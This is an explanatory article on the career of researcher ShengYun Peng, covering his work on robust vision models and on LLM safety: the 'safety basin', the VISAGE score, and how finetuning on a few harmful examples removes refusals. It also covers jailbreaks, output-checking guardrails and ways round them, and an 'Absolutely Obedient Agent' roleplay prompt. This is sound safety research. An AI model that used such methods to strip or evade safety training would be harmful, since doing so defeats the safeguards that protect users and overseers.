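# ShengYun (Anthony) Peng: career and research on robust and safe AI models

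## Education, internships and current position

ShengYun (Anthony) Peng is a machine learning researcher who works on making AI models safe and hard to fool. He trained at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, in Duen Horng (Polo) Chau's research group. Other researchers know him mainly for the "safety basin", a 2024 finding about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Companies adapt LLMs by training them further, and this can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. On his GitHub profile, Peng describes his work as the first to explain why a small amount of unsafe training data is enough to undo a model's safety training, the practical problem that leads people to cite it.

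### Basic concepts of language model safety

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behavior. *Finetuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to a task. *Safety alignment* is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. *Safety Alignment of Generative Foundation Models*, the abstract of a talk Peng gave on his dissertation, describes the two usual methods. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Both methods change the weights. Any later finetuning changes them too, so someone who adapts an aligned model to legal documents, for example, can accidentally weaken its refusals.

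A *jailbreak* leaves the weights alone. It is a prompt written to make a safety-aligned model answer a request it should refuse. Developers often put a second line of defense around the main model, a *guardrail model*, which is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or response is safe. To measure how well a model holds up, researchers send it a set of harmful requests and count the answers:

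attack success rate (ASR) = 100 × (harmful requests answered) / (harmful requests sent)

A model that answers 30 of 200 such requests has an ASR of 15%. A lower ASR means a safer model, but a model that refused everything would score 0% and be useless, so researchers also need to check for *overrefusal*, or refusing harmless requests.

### From civil engineering to computer science

Peng earned his first degree, in civil engineering, at Tongji University in Shanghai, where he studied from September 2015 to June 2020. Some of his early projects were unrelated to AI. His CV lists work on a 3D printer for concrete and a summer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences simulating flight control for a Cessna 172 and a cruise missile.

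A measurement problem led Peng toward machine learning. From October 2017, he worked under Ying Zhou in Tongji's State Key Laboratory of Disaster Reduction in Civil Engineering on ways to measure a structure's movement without contact. The resulting system films the structure from a fixed camera or a drone and uses a neural network to track its displacement in the video. Peng reports that several Chinese cities used the method to monitor the condition of structures.

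For the next few years he published mostly on object tracking, which means following one object from frame to frame in a video. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University he worked on trackers that combine ordinary and infrared video, so they can follow a target in poor light or when something partly hides it. By his account, one of them ranked first on RGBT234, a large benchmark for such video. He spent the second half of 2019 at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he built another tracker under Lei He. In the autumn after graduating he worked at Fudan University on software that reads an aircraft's dashboard from camera images.

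He began a master's degree at Georgia Tech in January 2021 and joined Chau's group as a research assistant that May. The doctorate, a PhD in computer science, began in January 2022, almost a year before he completed the master's. Chau gives the same sequence, with Peng as a master's researcher in the summer and fall of 2021 and a doctoral student from spring 2022. (They differ on the master's: Peng gives the field as computer science, Chau as computational science and engineering.)

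Peng's first research topic in Atlanta, before he began working on language models, also involved tracking. On an early version of his homepage, he described his field as adversarial machine learning and said he was studying how to defend object detectors and trackers against "digital and physical attacks". Such attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. A digital attack changes the pixels of an image, while a physical one changes something in the scene, such as a pattern on a person's clothes.

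### Chau's group

Chau received a PhD in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 with a thesis called *Data Mining Meets HCI* (human-computer interaction). The group, which calls itself the Polo Club of Data Science, still combines data mining and HCI, building interactive tools that help people understand large datasets and machine learning models. Web pages that show beginners how a model works step by step are among its best-known products. Chau says one of them, Transformer Explainer, has had more than 330,000 users. Peng is a coauthor of Diffusion Explainer, a sister project about a model that generates images.

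The group had worked on security well before Peng arrived. With Intel, it had developed ShapeShifter, an early physical attack on an object detector, and SHIELD, a defense for image models. Companies and agencies including Google, Microsoft, NASA and the Atlanta fire department have used much of the group's work, according to Georgia Tech's profile *Duen Horng (Polo) Chau*. This gave doctoral students existing contacts in industry, and Peng's first internship was in an area the group already knew.

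Peng also supervised younger researchers there. One of them, Mansi Phute, was the first author of *LLM Self Defense*, a 2023 paper on having a language model screen its own output for harmful content. Phute later became a doctoral student in the group. Chau says that ADP, a payroll and human resources company, adopted the paper's method for content moderation.

### Internships and the collaboration with Pin-Yu Chen

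Peng's first internship was at Intel in Hillsboro, Oregon, from May to August 2022. He worked in a security laboratory under Weilin Xu and Jason Martin on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Martin had published with Chau in 2019. Peng investigated which parts of an image model's architecture make it harder to fool, and the project continued long after the summer. He presented results at two of the program's meetings in 2023. The finished paper, whose coauthors included Xu and Martin, won a Best Poster award that year.

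He then moved from image models to language models. According to his biography for Georgia Tech's *HotCSE Seminar* of April 29, 2026, his thesis research has helped AI work at Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Intel and ADP "via internships and collaborations".

IBM is where the safety work has its main outside link. Pin-Yu Chen, a researcher there, is a coauthor of all three of the papers on which Peng's reputation in language model safety rests:

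| Paper | First public version | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Navigating the Safety Landscape* | May 2024 | the safety basin |
| *Shape it Up!* | May 2025 | STAR-DSS, a safer way to finetune |
| *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* | October 2025 | RECAP, training a model to recover from a bad start to its reasoning |

The Polo Club of Data Science lists the first of these as a project with IBM. The collaboration continued with the other two, which appeared a year or more later. On the first two papers, Chen is second author, after Peng, and Chau is last. An author list can't show who had which idea, so crediting Chen with the turn from images to language would be a guess. Still, Chen is the only person outside Georgia Tech on the safety basin paper, which he wrote with Peng, Chau and Matthew Hull, another of Chau's students.

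Peng's interests in these years went beyond safety. On GitHub he lists two 2025 papers on models that handle text together with images or video. One is about how to get the best results from a fixed amount of computing when a model answers questions about video. He also mentions a method, then under review, that doubles a language model's output speed.

The seminar biography doesn't specify whether Peng was an intern at Nvidia and Meta or worked with them from Atlanta. It gives no role or dates for either company, and the phrase "internships and collaborations" also covers other ties, such as ADP's research sponsorship.

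### Honors and grants

Peng's main research award is a Best Poster award at the 2023 British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC), one of five given to accepted papers, for the Intel work. As an undergraduate, he held China's National Scholarship for 2017–2018, which by his account goes to the top 2% of the country's undergraduates. In 2020, the city of Shanghai named him an outstanding graduate, an honor for the top 5%.

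The claim in the seminar biography is larger: "several first-author publications and awards" at six conferences. This doesn't mean he had a first-author paper and an award at each. For example, the EMNLP paper on his publication list is a survey whose first author is Seongmin Lee, also of Chau's group. His two first-author papers in the main program of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, are the safety basin paper in 2024 and *Shape it Up!* in 2025.

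He also helped write two successful funding proposals. The larger brought in $1.1 million from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, for work from 2024 to 2026 on physical attacks against systems that interpret aerial images, and on defenses against them. Chau and Wenke Lee are the principal investigators. The other brought in $250,000 from ADP for 2022–2023, under Chau, Chao Zhang and Srijan Kumar, for software that understands documents. Peng's part was a system for reading tables, which he and Chau presented at ADP in March 2024. Georgia Tech says his research contributed to over $1.4 million in industry grants. These two total $1.35 million, so he must have contributed to at least one other, smaller grant.

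The table reader, UniTable, is his most popular software. On his GitHub profile it has 514 stars (the site's equivalent of a bookmark), compared with 33 for the safety basin code and 7 for STAR-DSS. Stars measure how many people find a tool handy, and far more people have a use for a table reader than for a research tool that probes a model's refusals.

### Dissertation and current position

Peng passed his thesis proposal, the examination at which a committee approves a doctoral student's dissertation plan, in November 2025. On April 29, 2026, he presented the research in a talk titled "Safety Alignment of Generative Foundation Models" at a lunchtime seminar that doctoral students run for one another. Georgia Tech did not announce the talk as a defense, the public examination that completes a doctorate.

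In the abstract he describes three ways aligned models still fail. People can jailbreak them into revealing harmful content, they often refuse harmless questions, and they fail to stay safe in what he calls adversarial scenarios. This last category is broad and presumably includes finetuning that removes a model's refusals, the subject of his best-known paper, since the abstract doesn't mention it separately.

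The dissertation has three parts. The first, "Understanding and shaping the safety landscape of LLMs", probably covers the safety basin and STAR-DSS, judging by the titles of the two papers. The second is about "internalizing safety" in models that reason in steps and can act on the result. RECAP fits there because it trains the model itself to notice and correct unsafe reasoning, whereas a guardrail model would inspect the result from outside. The third, on "multimodal perception", concerns models that take in images as well as text, and returns to the subject Peng started with in Atlanta. The abstract doesn't assign papers to parts, so this matching is an inference, and it is least certain for the third part.

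The seminar is also the latest dated evidence of his position, showing that he was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Georgia Tech on April 29, 2026. No notice of a defense or of a first job after the doctorate has been found. A June 2026 copy of Georgia Tech's *PhD Students* directory still listed him, but the page is undated and lists one student twice, so it is weak evidence that he was still enrolled.

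Peng's dissertation abstract is the closest thing to a broad statement of his views on AI risk, and it covers only failures that researchers can measure in existing models. His papers and talks are the best sources for his views on safety. The writing for a wider public that he mentions on GitHub is a series of technical tutorials on distributed systems (software that runs across many computers), which he says has had more than 33,000 readers.

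## Early research on robust vision models and visual explanation

Peng's earliest papers focused on accurate measurement rather than adversarial attacks. For *A novel DNN tracking algorithm for structural system identification*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2021) filmed a five-storey structure on a shaking table, a platform that imitates an earthquake, and used the video to measure how far the structure moved. An operator marks the object to follow in the first frame, a neural network finds it in every later frame, and software corrects for lens distortion and converts pixels to metric units. The method works with a cellphone camera and doesn't require a target attached to the building. For drone video, the researchers first corrected for the drone's own movement. Compared with matching feature points, the network improved measurement accuracy by 66.16% with ordinary cameras and 57.54% with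 drones.

His general-purpose tracker from UCLA came out a year earlier. It is a Siamese network, which runs the same layers on a picture of the target and on the new frame, then finds where the two outputs match best. Most such trackers, including the widely used SiamRPN, laid many preset boxes ("anchors") over the frame and evaluated each one. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Anchor Free Tracking*, dropped the boxes and had the network predict the target's center and size directly, once per frame. The tracker ran at 136 frames per second. They reported accuracy gains of 5.97% to 12.4% over the best anchor-based trackers on five benchmarks, with one exception. That range seems overstated, since the paper also reports a gain of only 0.93% over SiamRPN on one precision measure.

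They also trained eight versions of the underlying network to find out which design tracked best. The best version had a success rate of 0.638 on one benchmark, while a version with extra layers reached only 0.319. At Georgia Tech, Peng compared network designs on a much larger scale and also tested them against attacks.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

To make a digital adversarial example from an image x, an attacker searches for an altered image x′ that makes the model's error as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a set amount, ε. With ε = 4/255, no color value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 changes by more than 4, which is very hard for a person to see. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes which way to change each pixel to raise the error, takes a small step, reduces any total change larger than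 ε back to ε, and repeats.

Physical attacks, such as a strange poster on a wall, can be as visible as the attacker likes. Peng's first defense paper was about these attacks. In *SkeleVision*, Das, Peng and Chau (2022) attacked SiamRPN, the tracker Peng had competed with in 2020, by putting a pattern on a patch of the background. When a person walks past the patch, the tracker's box can jump to it and stay there. As a defense, they trained the tracker to locate 17 points on the human body while it learned to follow people. They hoped this would lead the network to use features that a patch couldn't easily imitate.

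Each tracker's score measured how well its box overlapped the true one, with 100 as a perfect match. On simulated video, a ten-step attack cut the ordinary tracker's score from 69.45 to 48.25, while the tracker with a modest amount of body-point training scored 51.88. After 1,000 steps the two scored 20.54 and 21.05, so the training slowed the attack but did not stop it. The advantage was larger on real videos with a digitally added patch, where the tracker with body-point training scored 52.45 after 100 steps and the ordinary one scored 44.92.

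Adversarial training is the more common defense, and the one Peng used next. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked image. In symbols, for a network f with weights θ and an error measure L, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ of L(f_θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker finding the worst allowed version of image x, and the outer minimum is the developer choosing weights that still give the correct label y. Training this way is slow because every step includes an attack. A faster variant uses an attack that needs less computation and can train ResNet-50, a standard network, in under 13 hours, which made it practical to compare many designs.

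### Which parts of a network make it robust

Most research on adversarial training had tried to improve the training. At Intel, Peng studied the network's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged. Bigger networks tend to be more robust, so a new component can look helpful just because it adds weights. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the size at about 26 million weights while training over 150 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They drew 18 guidelines from the results. One was a warning that combining three width settings made the network less robust, even though each setting helped on its own.

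Later that year, the same group cut the list down to three principles in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about which components help, mostly from tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. Peng and his coauthors wanted rules that would also hold on ImageNet. They varied four components of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

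Each stage of a network of this kind has a depth (D), the number of blocks, and a width (W), the number of channels. The researchers calculated W/D for every stage except the last and averaged the results. The most robust networks had an average ratio between 7.5 and 13.5, whereas ResNet-50 has 32. In their redesign, the three stages counted have widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, which gives (7.2 + 9 + 10.8) / 3, or about 9. The redesigned network is deeper and narrower than the original but has the same total size.

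The *stem* consists of the first layers an image passes through. In some newer networks, the stem cuts the image into separate square patches. Stems with overlapping filters that shrink the image more gradually were more robust, and patch-based stems also became more robust as the overlap between patches increased.

The third principle consists of the activation function described below and *squeeze-and-excitation blocks*, small add-ons that turn channels up or down depending on the image. Earlier work had found that the blocks hurt robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and his coauthors suspected that the cause was a setting called the reduction ratio, which the earlier researchers had tested only at 16. Their own tests only partly support this. Robustness fell as the ratio rose, but at 16 the block still raised it slightly, from 48.38% to 48.89%, so something else must also have differed between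 the two studies.

Each layer applies an *activation function* to its output. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner. Models were more robust with SiLU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

Adding the changes to ResNet-50 one at a time gave these accuracies on ImageNet, with almost no increase in size:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack, ε = 4/255 |
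| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depth and width | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose as well, so robustness didn't come at the expense of ordinary performance.

For the final tests they used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, three with full access to the network and one without. They compared standard networks with redesigned versions trained in the same way:

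| Dataset | ε | Gain in AutoAttack accuracy (percentage points) | Best redesigned network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.48 to 9.18 | 48.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.31 to 3.51 | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.21 to 2.98 | 38.73% |

The abstract reports a gain of 1 to 3 points on the two CIFAR datasets, but 5 of the 14 CIFAR-10 comparisons are below 1 point. The ImageNet result is much stronger, and also more useful because earlier findings were in doubt on ImageNet.

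Training made a bigger difference than architecture on CIFAR-10. The largest standard network correctly classified 50.19% of images under attack with ordinary adversarial training, 65.02% with a recipe that added a million computer-generated images, and 70.69% with fifty million. The redesign raised those scores by 1.94, 1.31 and 0.38 points. The 0.38-point gain was enough for first place in 2023 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, according to the conference poster by Xu, Peng and colleagues. The winning model still misclassified nearly three in ten images under attack, and its rank may have changed since then.

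### Visual tools and table recognition

*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) presents a web page that follows a clean image and its attacked version side by side through an object detector. This shows where in the network an attack causes errors, while an accuracy figure shows only that the attack worked. Peng is the fifth of seven authors and had mentored the first author, Sivapriya Vellaichamy. In one example, a photograph of a kite, the clean image activates the detector's early layers only around the kite. The attacked image causes scattered activity across the sky, where the detector then reports cars. In another example, a photograph of a train, the early layers look nearly the same for both images, and the difference appears later, in the part that positions the bounding box.

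Diffusion Explainer (2023) applies the group's visual approach to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It does not address attacks. Peng's CV lists him as fifth of ten authors. These tools were mainly other people's projects, and his place in the author lists suggests a supporting role.

He led the work on tables with ADP. Table recognition turns a picture of a table into HTML, the code of web pages. Earlier systems used separate methods to find the rows and columns, locate each cell and read its text. In *UniTable*, Peng, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2024) wrote all three outputs as sequences of text, with each cell's position given as four numbers. They could then train for all three the way people train language models, by predicting the next item in the sequence.

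UniTable also handled the stem differently from Peng's 2023 workshop paper, *High-Performance Transformers for Table Structure Recognition Need Early Convolutions*. Networks that cut a table image into separate patches had performed poorly, but UniTable kept the patches and changed the training. Before showing the network any labeled tables, Peng's team hid about 40% of each of two million unlabeled images and had the network predict the missing parts. On SynthTabNet, a set of 600,000 tables, this raised the score for table structure from 84.04% to 99.18%.

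The system beat earlier methods on four of five large datasets. An older method did better on the fifth, PubTables-1M, where Peng and colleagues found inconsistent labels affecting more than half the training set. They also showed the system handling complex tables that GPT-4o got wrong, though GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### LLM Self Defense and the move to language models

Peng's first paper on language model safety was Phute's *LLM Self Defense*, on which he was fourth of seven authors. Cory Cornelius of Intel, who had worked on both architecture papers, was also a co-author.

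After a model writes a response, the system inserts it into a fixed prompt that asks whether the text is harmful, then sends the prompt to another instance of a language model. If the answer is yes, the system can withhold the response. The method needs no finetuning and no changes to the user's prompt. Because the second model checks the response, disguising a harmful request is less effective at getting harmful text past it.

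The authors tested the check on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two prominent models of the time, using attacks that included cleverly worded prompts and a technique that forces the model to begin by agreeing to the request. Phute reports that the check cut the attack success rate to "virtually 0" with both models.

The result is strong for such a simple method, but narrow. The attack success rate doesn't measure how many harmless responses the filter blocks. The attacks also targeted only the model that writes the response. An attacker who knows about the check could try to get a response that fools the checker too, for instance by asking for it in code. Every response also requires a second call to a model.

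In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues are less optimistic about filters in general, which they say reduce harm only to a limited extent. They add that the main alternative, safety training, doesn't always work against new attacks and often risks making a model less capable. Guardrail models trained specifically for filtering have since replaced the general-purpose model that *LLM Self Defense* used with an instruction. They can be much smaller than the model they protect, and can check the user's prompt before the main model answers.

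Peng then turned to the model's own weights. Peng's CV lists an internship at IBM Research from February to May 2024, the month in which the safety basin paper appeared. (It also lists two at Meta, one from May to December 2024 and another that began in May 2025.)

The safety basin paper's method seems closer to the vision work than to *LLM Self Defense*, although this is an inference from the papers and not Peng's own account. A robustness test changes the input by increasing amounts and records how quickly performance falls. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 52.15% to 38.96% and then 15.83% as ε, the size of the change, rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. For the safety basin, Peng changed the model's weights instead of an image's pixels and plotted how often the model still refused.

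## The safety basin and how finetuning removes safety training

By 2024, researchers knew that a little finetuning could undo a model's safety alignment, but the reason was unclear. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had finetuned Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, and both models stopped refusing harmful requests. Qiusi Zhan and colleagues had used 340 examples and OpenAI's finetuning service to remove GPT-4's protections, with a 95% success rate. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues asked why this is so easy, how fast it happens and whether all open models are equally vulnerable.

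Peng changed the weights of aligned models at random and found that the models stayed safe even after quite large changes. He was testing the idea, suggested by earlier results, that almost any change to an aligned model's weights makes it unsafe.

### How the test works

The method plots safety against distance from the original weights:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here θ is the model's weights and d is a direction, a list of numbers giving the relative change to each weight. The number α sets how far the weights move in that direction, and S is the safety measure, in this case the attack success rate (ASR).

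To get a random direction, the researchers draw a random number for every weight and then rescale the numbers layer by layer. If r_i is the set of random numbers for layer i, and ‖ ‖ means overall size (the square root of the sum of squares), then

d_i = (r_i / ‖r_i‖) × ‖θ_i‖

With this scaling, α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its own size. A layer of size 50 changes by 5, and a layer of size 2 changes by 0.2. Without the scaling, the same noise could badly damage a small layer and hardly affect a large one, and plots of different models would not be comparable.

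They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step they sent the altered model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, and searched its answers for refusal phrases. Mapping one direction takes about 1,600 answers. They also mapped pairs of random directions, which takes about 32,000 answers per pair.

### The basin

The first plot followed the straight line between two versions of Llama 2, the base model and the chat model Meta made by aligning it. The ASR stayed flat around the chat model, which surprised Peng and colleagues. The plot also showed a weakness in keyword detection. Given the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal.

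They then tried random directions in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5. Near its original weights, each model refused about as reliably as before. Beyond a certain distance, its refusals collapsed in "a sharp, step-like drop". A lower ASR is safer, so the graph has a flat floor and steep walls, which give the "safety basin" its name. The basin's width and depth differed between models, and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

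The same shape appeared for Llama 2 when a guardrail model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers instead of keyword detection. It also appeared with a second set of requests in place of AdvBench, based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

A model that has stopped refusing might be broken, so they also checked whether Llama 2 could still write sensibly. At α = −0.25, it solved a short arithmetic problem and also complied with a request for a tutorial on creating viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused the tutorial but misread the arithmetic problem. Its fluency generally failed once α passed ±0.4, and at both ends of the range it produced only strings of unconnected words.

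Keyword detection counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so those strings of words count too. The outer edges of the plots therefore show a model that no longer works, which poses little danger. The worrying region is further in, where the model is still fluent but no longer refuses. The evidence for that region comes from one model and one random direction.

### The VISAGE score

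To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR) over the sampled values of α, counting only points where ASR < 100

They average the result over three random directions, after finding that eight directions gave nearly the same answer.

The condition at the end of the formula makes a big difference to the score. A hypothetical model with ASRs of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 100 at five sampled points has safety margins of 100, 100, 95, 90 and 0. The average of all five margins is 77, but the condition excludes the last point, so the score is (100 + 100 + 95 + 90) / 4, or 96.25.

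The wording around the formula is less clear. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average over "all models we have sampled", which would give 77, and the instructions for their public code don't mention any exclusion. The published scores fit the formula better than this description. Llama 2 scores 85.32, so if every point counted, its ASR would have to average less than 15% over the whole range. That is hard to reconcile with a model that had already lost its refusals well before the edges of the plot.

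If the formula is right, VISAGE measures the depth of the basin and mostly ignores its width. A model that refuses everything at four of 20 points and nothing at the other 16 would score 100, the same as a model that refuses everything at all 20. The paper calls the score an average depth and lists width as a separate measure for future work.

The cutoff can also lower a model's score when the model becomes slightly safer. Suppose the invented model refused one of the 80 requests at its last point, so that its ASR there was 98.75 instead of 100. That point would now count, and the score would fall from 96.25 to 77.25.

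| Model | ASR with original weights (520 requests) | VISAGE, one direction at a time | VISAGE, two directions at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.40 | 77.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 68.87 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 64.45 |

All four models refuse almost everything with their original weights, so an ordinary safety test shows little difference between them. VISAGE gives them different scores and ranks them in the same order whether it uses one direction or two. These differences are useful only if they predict something.

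### What finetuning does to the model

Peng and colleagues claim that VISAGE measures the risk from finetuning before anyone does the finetuning, and without knowing what data the user will bring. They tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model trained on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, going through them five times, and then received all 520 AdvBench requests:

| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
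| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.2% |

Most of the damage comes from the first ten examples. Llama 2, which has the higher VISAGE score, ended up with the lower ASR each time, as predicted. But this is weak support for the score, because with only two models, chance alone would get the order right half the time. The gap is also small, at 4.0 points after ten examples and 1.3 after a hundred, and neither model could be called safe by then. Llama 2 also had the lower ASR before finetuning, so an ordinary safety test would have led to the same prediction.

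The published comparison leaves out Llama 3, which would have been a better test. Llama 3 scores higher than Llama 2 on VISAGE but has a slightly higher ASR with its original weights, so the two measures give opposite predictions about which model should hold up better.

The paper's finetuning table mistakenly lists Vicuna's VISAGE score as 73.26 instead of the 77.37 given elsewhere. The wrong number was probably copied from Llama 2, which scores 73.26 with two directions. Vicuna ranks below Llama 2 with either score.

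The last column is more useful in practice. Adding 100 safe examples, which Federico Bianchi and colleagues had written for an earlier study, kept both models' refusals intact even though the harmful examples were still in the data. These runs went through the data ten times instead of five. A company that finetunes models for its customers can add safe examples to whatever they upload. This won't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals, because they will leave the safe examples out. Peng's later method, STAR-DSS, is also a remedy for whoever controls the training.

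### The path out of the basin

To see what happens during finetuning, the researchers saved Llama 2's weights after each pass through the data and plotted them on a map of the ASR. One axis ran from the original weights to those of the model trained on harmful examples. The other pointed toward the model trained on the mixture, adjusted to be perpendicular to the first. Random directions would have shown almost none of this movement, because finetuning moves the weights in only a few of the billions of possible directions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them.

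On this map, each pass through the harmful data moves the model further from its starting point until it leaves the basin, while the model trained on the mixture stays inside. Peng and colleagues therefore write that finetuning compromises safety by "dragging the model away from the safety basin", and Peng's claim to have explained the effect first is based on this finding.

The safety basin only partly explains how finetuning removes safety training. The basin is by definition the region where the model refuses, so a model that answers 95% of harmful requests must be outside it. The map does show that the same model could have reached safe weights nearby with slightly different data, but it doesn't show why ten examples are enough to make the model unsafe. If the basin is wide, a short round of finetuning should end inside it. Finetuning must therefore move the weights in unusual directions,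 in which the edge is much closer and which random sampling will almost never find. Similarly, image models usually withstand random noise but fail when an attacker chooses a change of the same size, which is why Peng's earlier robustness tests used deliberate attacks.

### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's message. Peng and colleagues recalculated VISAGE for six models with different system prompts. The "roleplay" prompt gives the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Llama 2's prompt contains fairly long instructions to avoid harmful answers.

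| Model | No prompt | Default prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Roleplay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.10 | none | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |

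Mistral v0.1's score, for example, drops from 74.11 to 20.78 without the prompt. A prompt also protects altered copies of the model inside the basin, since the score averages over those copies.

Llama 2's prompt beats an empty prompt in every model, but compared with the model's own default prompt, it lowers the score by 8.35 points in Mistral v0.2 and 1.85 in Vicuna v1.3. The paper's claim that it "universally enhances safety across models" is therefore too strong. A prompt that other researchers had optimized for Mistral v0.2's safety scored 75.53, also below the default. The printed version of that prompt has "should have include" in place of "should not include" in the instruction about harmful content, which may be part of the reason.

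Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Telling the models to be absolutely obedient raised Llama 2's score slightly and Vicuna v1.5's by more than four points, and it's hard to see why that would make either model safer.

The prompts also affect the ranking of the four main models. Llama 3 had no default prompt, so its leading score of 90.40 comes from using Llama 2's. With no prompt, Llama 3 and Llama 2 score almost the same, at 81.10 and 80.68. If all four use Llama 2's prompt, Vicuna v1.5 overtakes Mistral v0.2. A VISAGE score therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and comparing models is only fair if their prompts match. The prompt can even change the shape of the basin. Without a system prompt, one version of Vicuna was at a local peak of the ASR, so small random changes to its weights made it safer.

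Jailbreaks were also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Prompts that worked on the original model often failed on a slightly altered copy, although the Llama 2 test included only four working prompts. Altering the weights before each answer might block some attacks, but according to the paper, attackers could design prompts that work on many altered copies at once.

### Narrow directions

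Later researchers looked for the directions that random sampling misses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version to get an "alignment direction". This is the same line that Peng's first plot followed. They also finetuned models on harmful data to get a "harmful direction", and measured how far a model could move each way before it became unsafe:

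| Model | Tolerated change, alignment direction | Tolerated change, harmful direction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This fills in much of what the original explanation left out. The basin is wide in most directions but very narrow in the directions that harmful finetuning takes, so a small step in one of those directions is enough to leave it.

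Only some changes perpendicular to the alignment direction can be dangerous, so Yang and colleagues are too broad when they describe the danger as coming from perpendicular changes. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng's plots show that models tolerate random changes well.

Their finetuning method, AsFT, restricts all of them anyway. It trains the model to minimize

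task error + λ × (size of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test, four models learned to classify news articles from 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. With ordinary finetuning, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of 43.1% of malicious requests. AsFT cut this to 7.6%, and average accuracy on the news task fell only from 88.3% to 87.8%. When the researchers penalized changes along the alignment direction instead, the unsafe answers did not decrease, which is good evidence that the direction matters and that the benefit doesn't come just from holding the weights still. AsFT normally needs the base model's weights as well as the aligned ones, but many developers of open models publish both.

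The same experiment includes the comparison missing from Peng's test of VISAGE. After ordinary finetuning, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious requests and Llama 3 to 73.6%, although VISAGE ranks Llama 3 as safer. The experiment used different data and a lighter form of finetuning than Peng's test, and the system prompts may have differed, so it doesn't refute the score. Still, the ranking was far off in this case, and there is little evidence to support the score.

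### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues also concluded that the basin shape is "unique to the safety" of language models. They had tested Llama 2 along one random direction on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its accuracy changed gradually, with no sudden drop. (Their abstract describes performance as peaking at the original weights. In the foreign policy subject it was slightly better at α = 0.15.)

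Huanran Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for mathematics and coding as well as safety. In their account, initial training on large amounts of text creates a basin for basic language ability, and later training stages add basins for specific skills near it.

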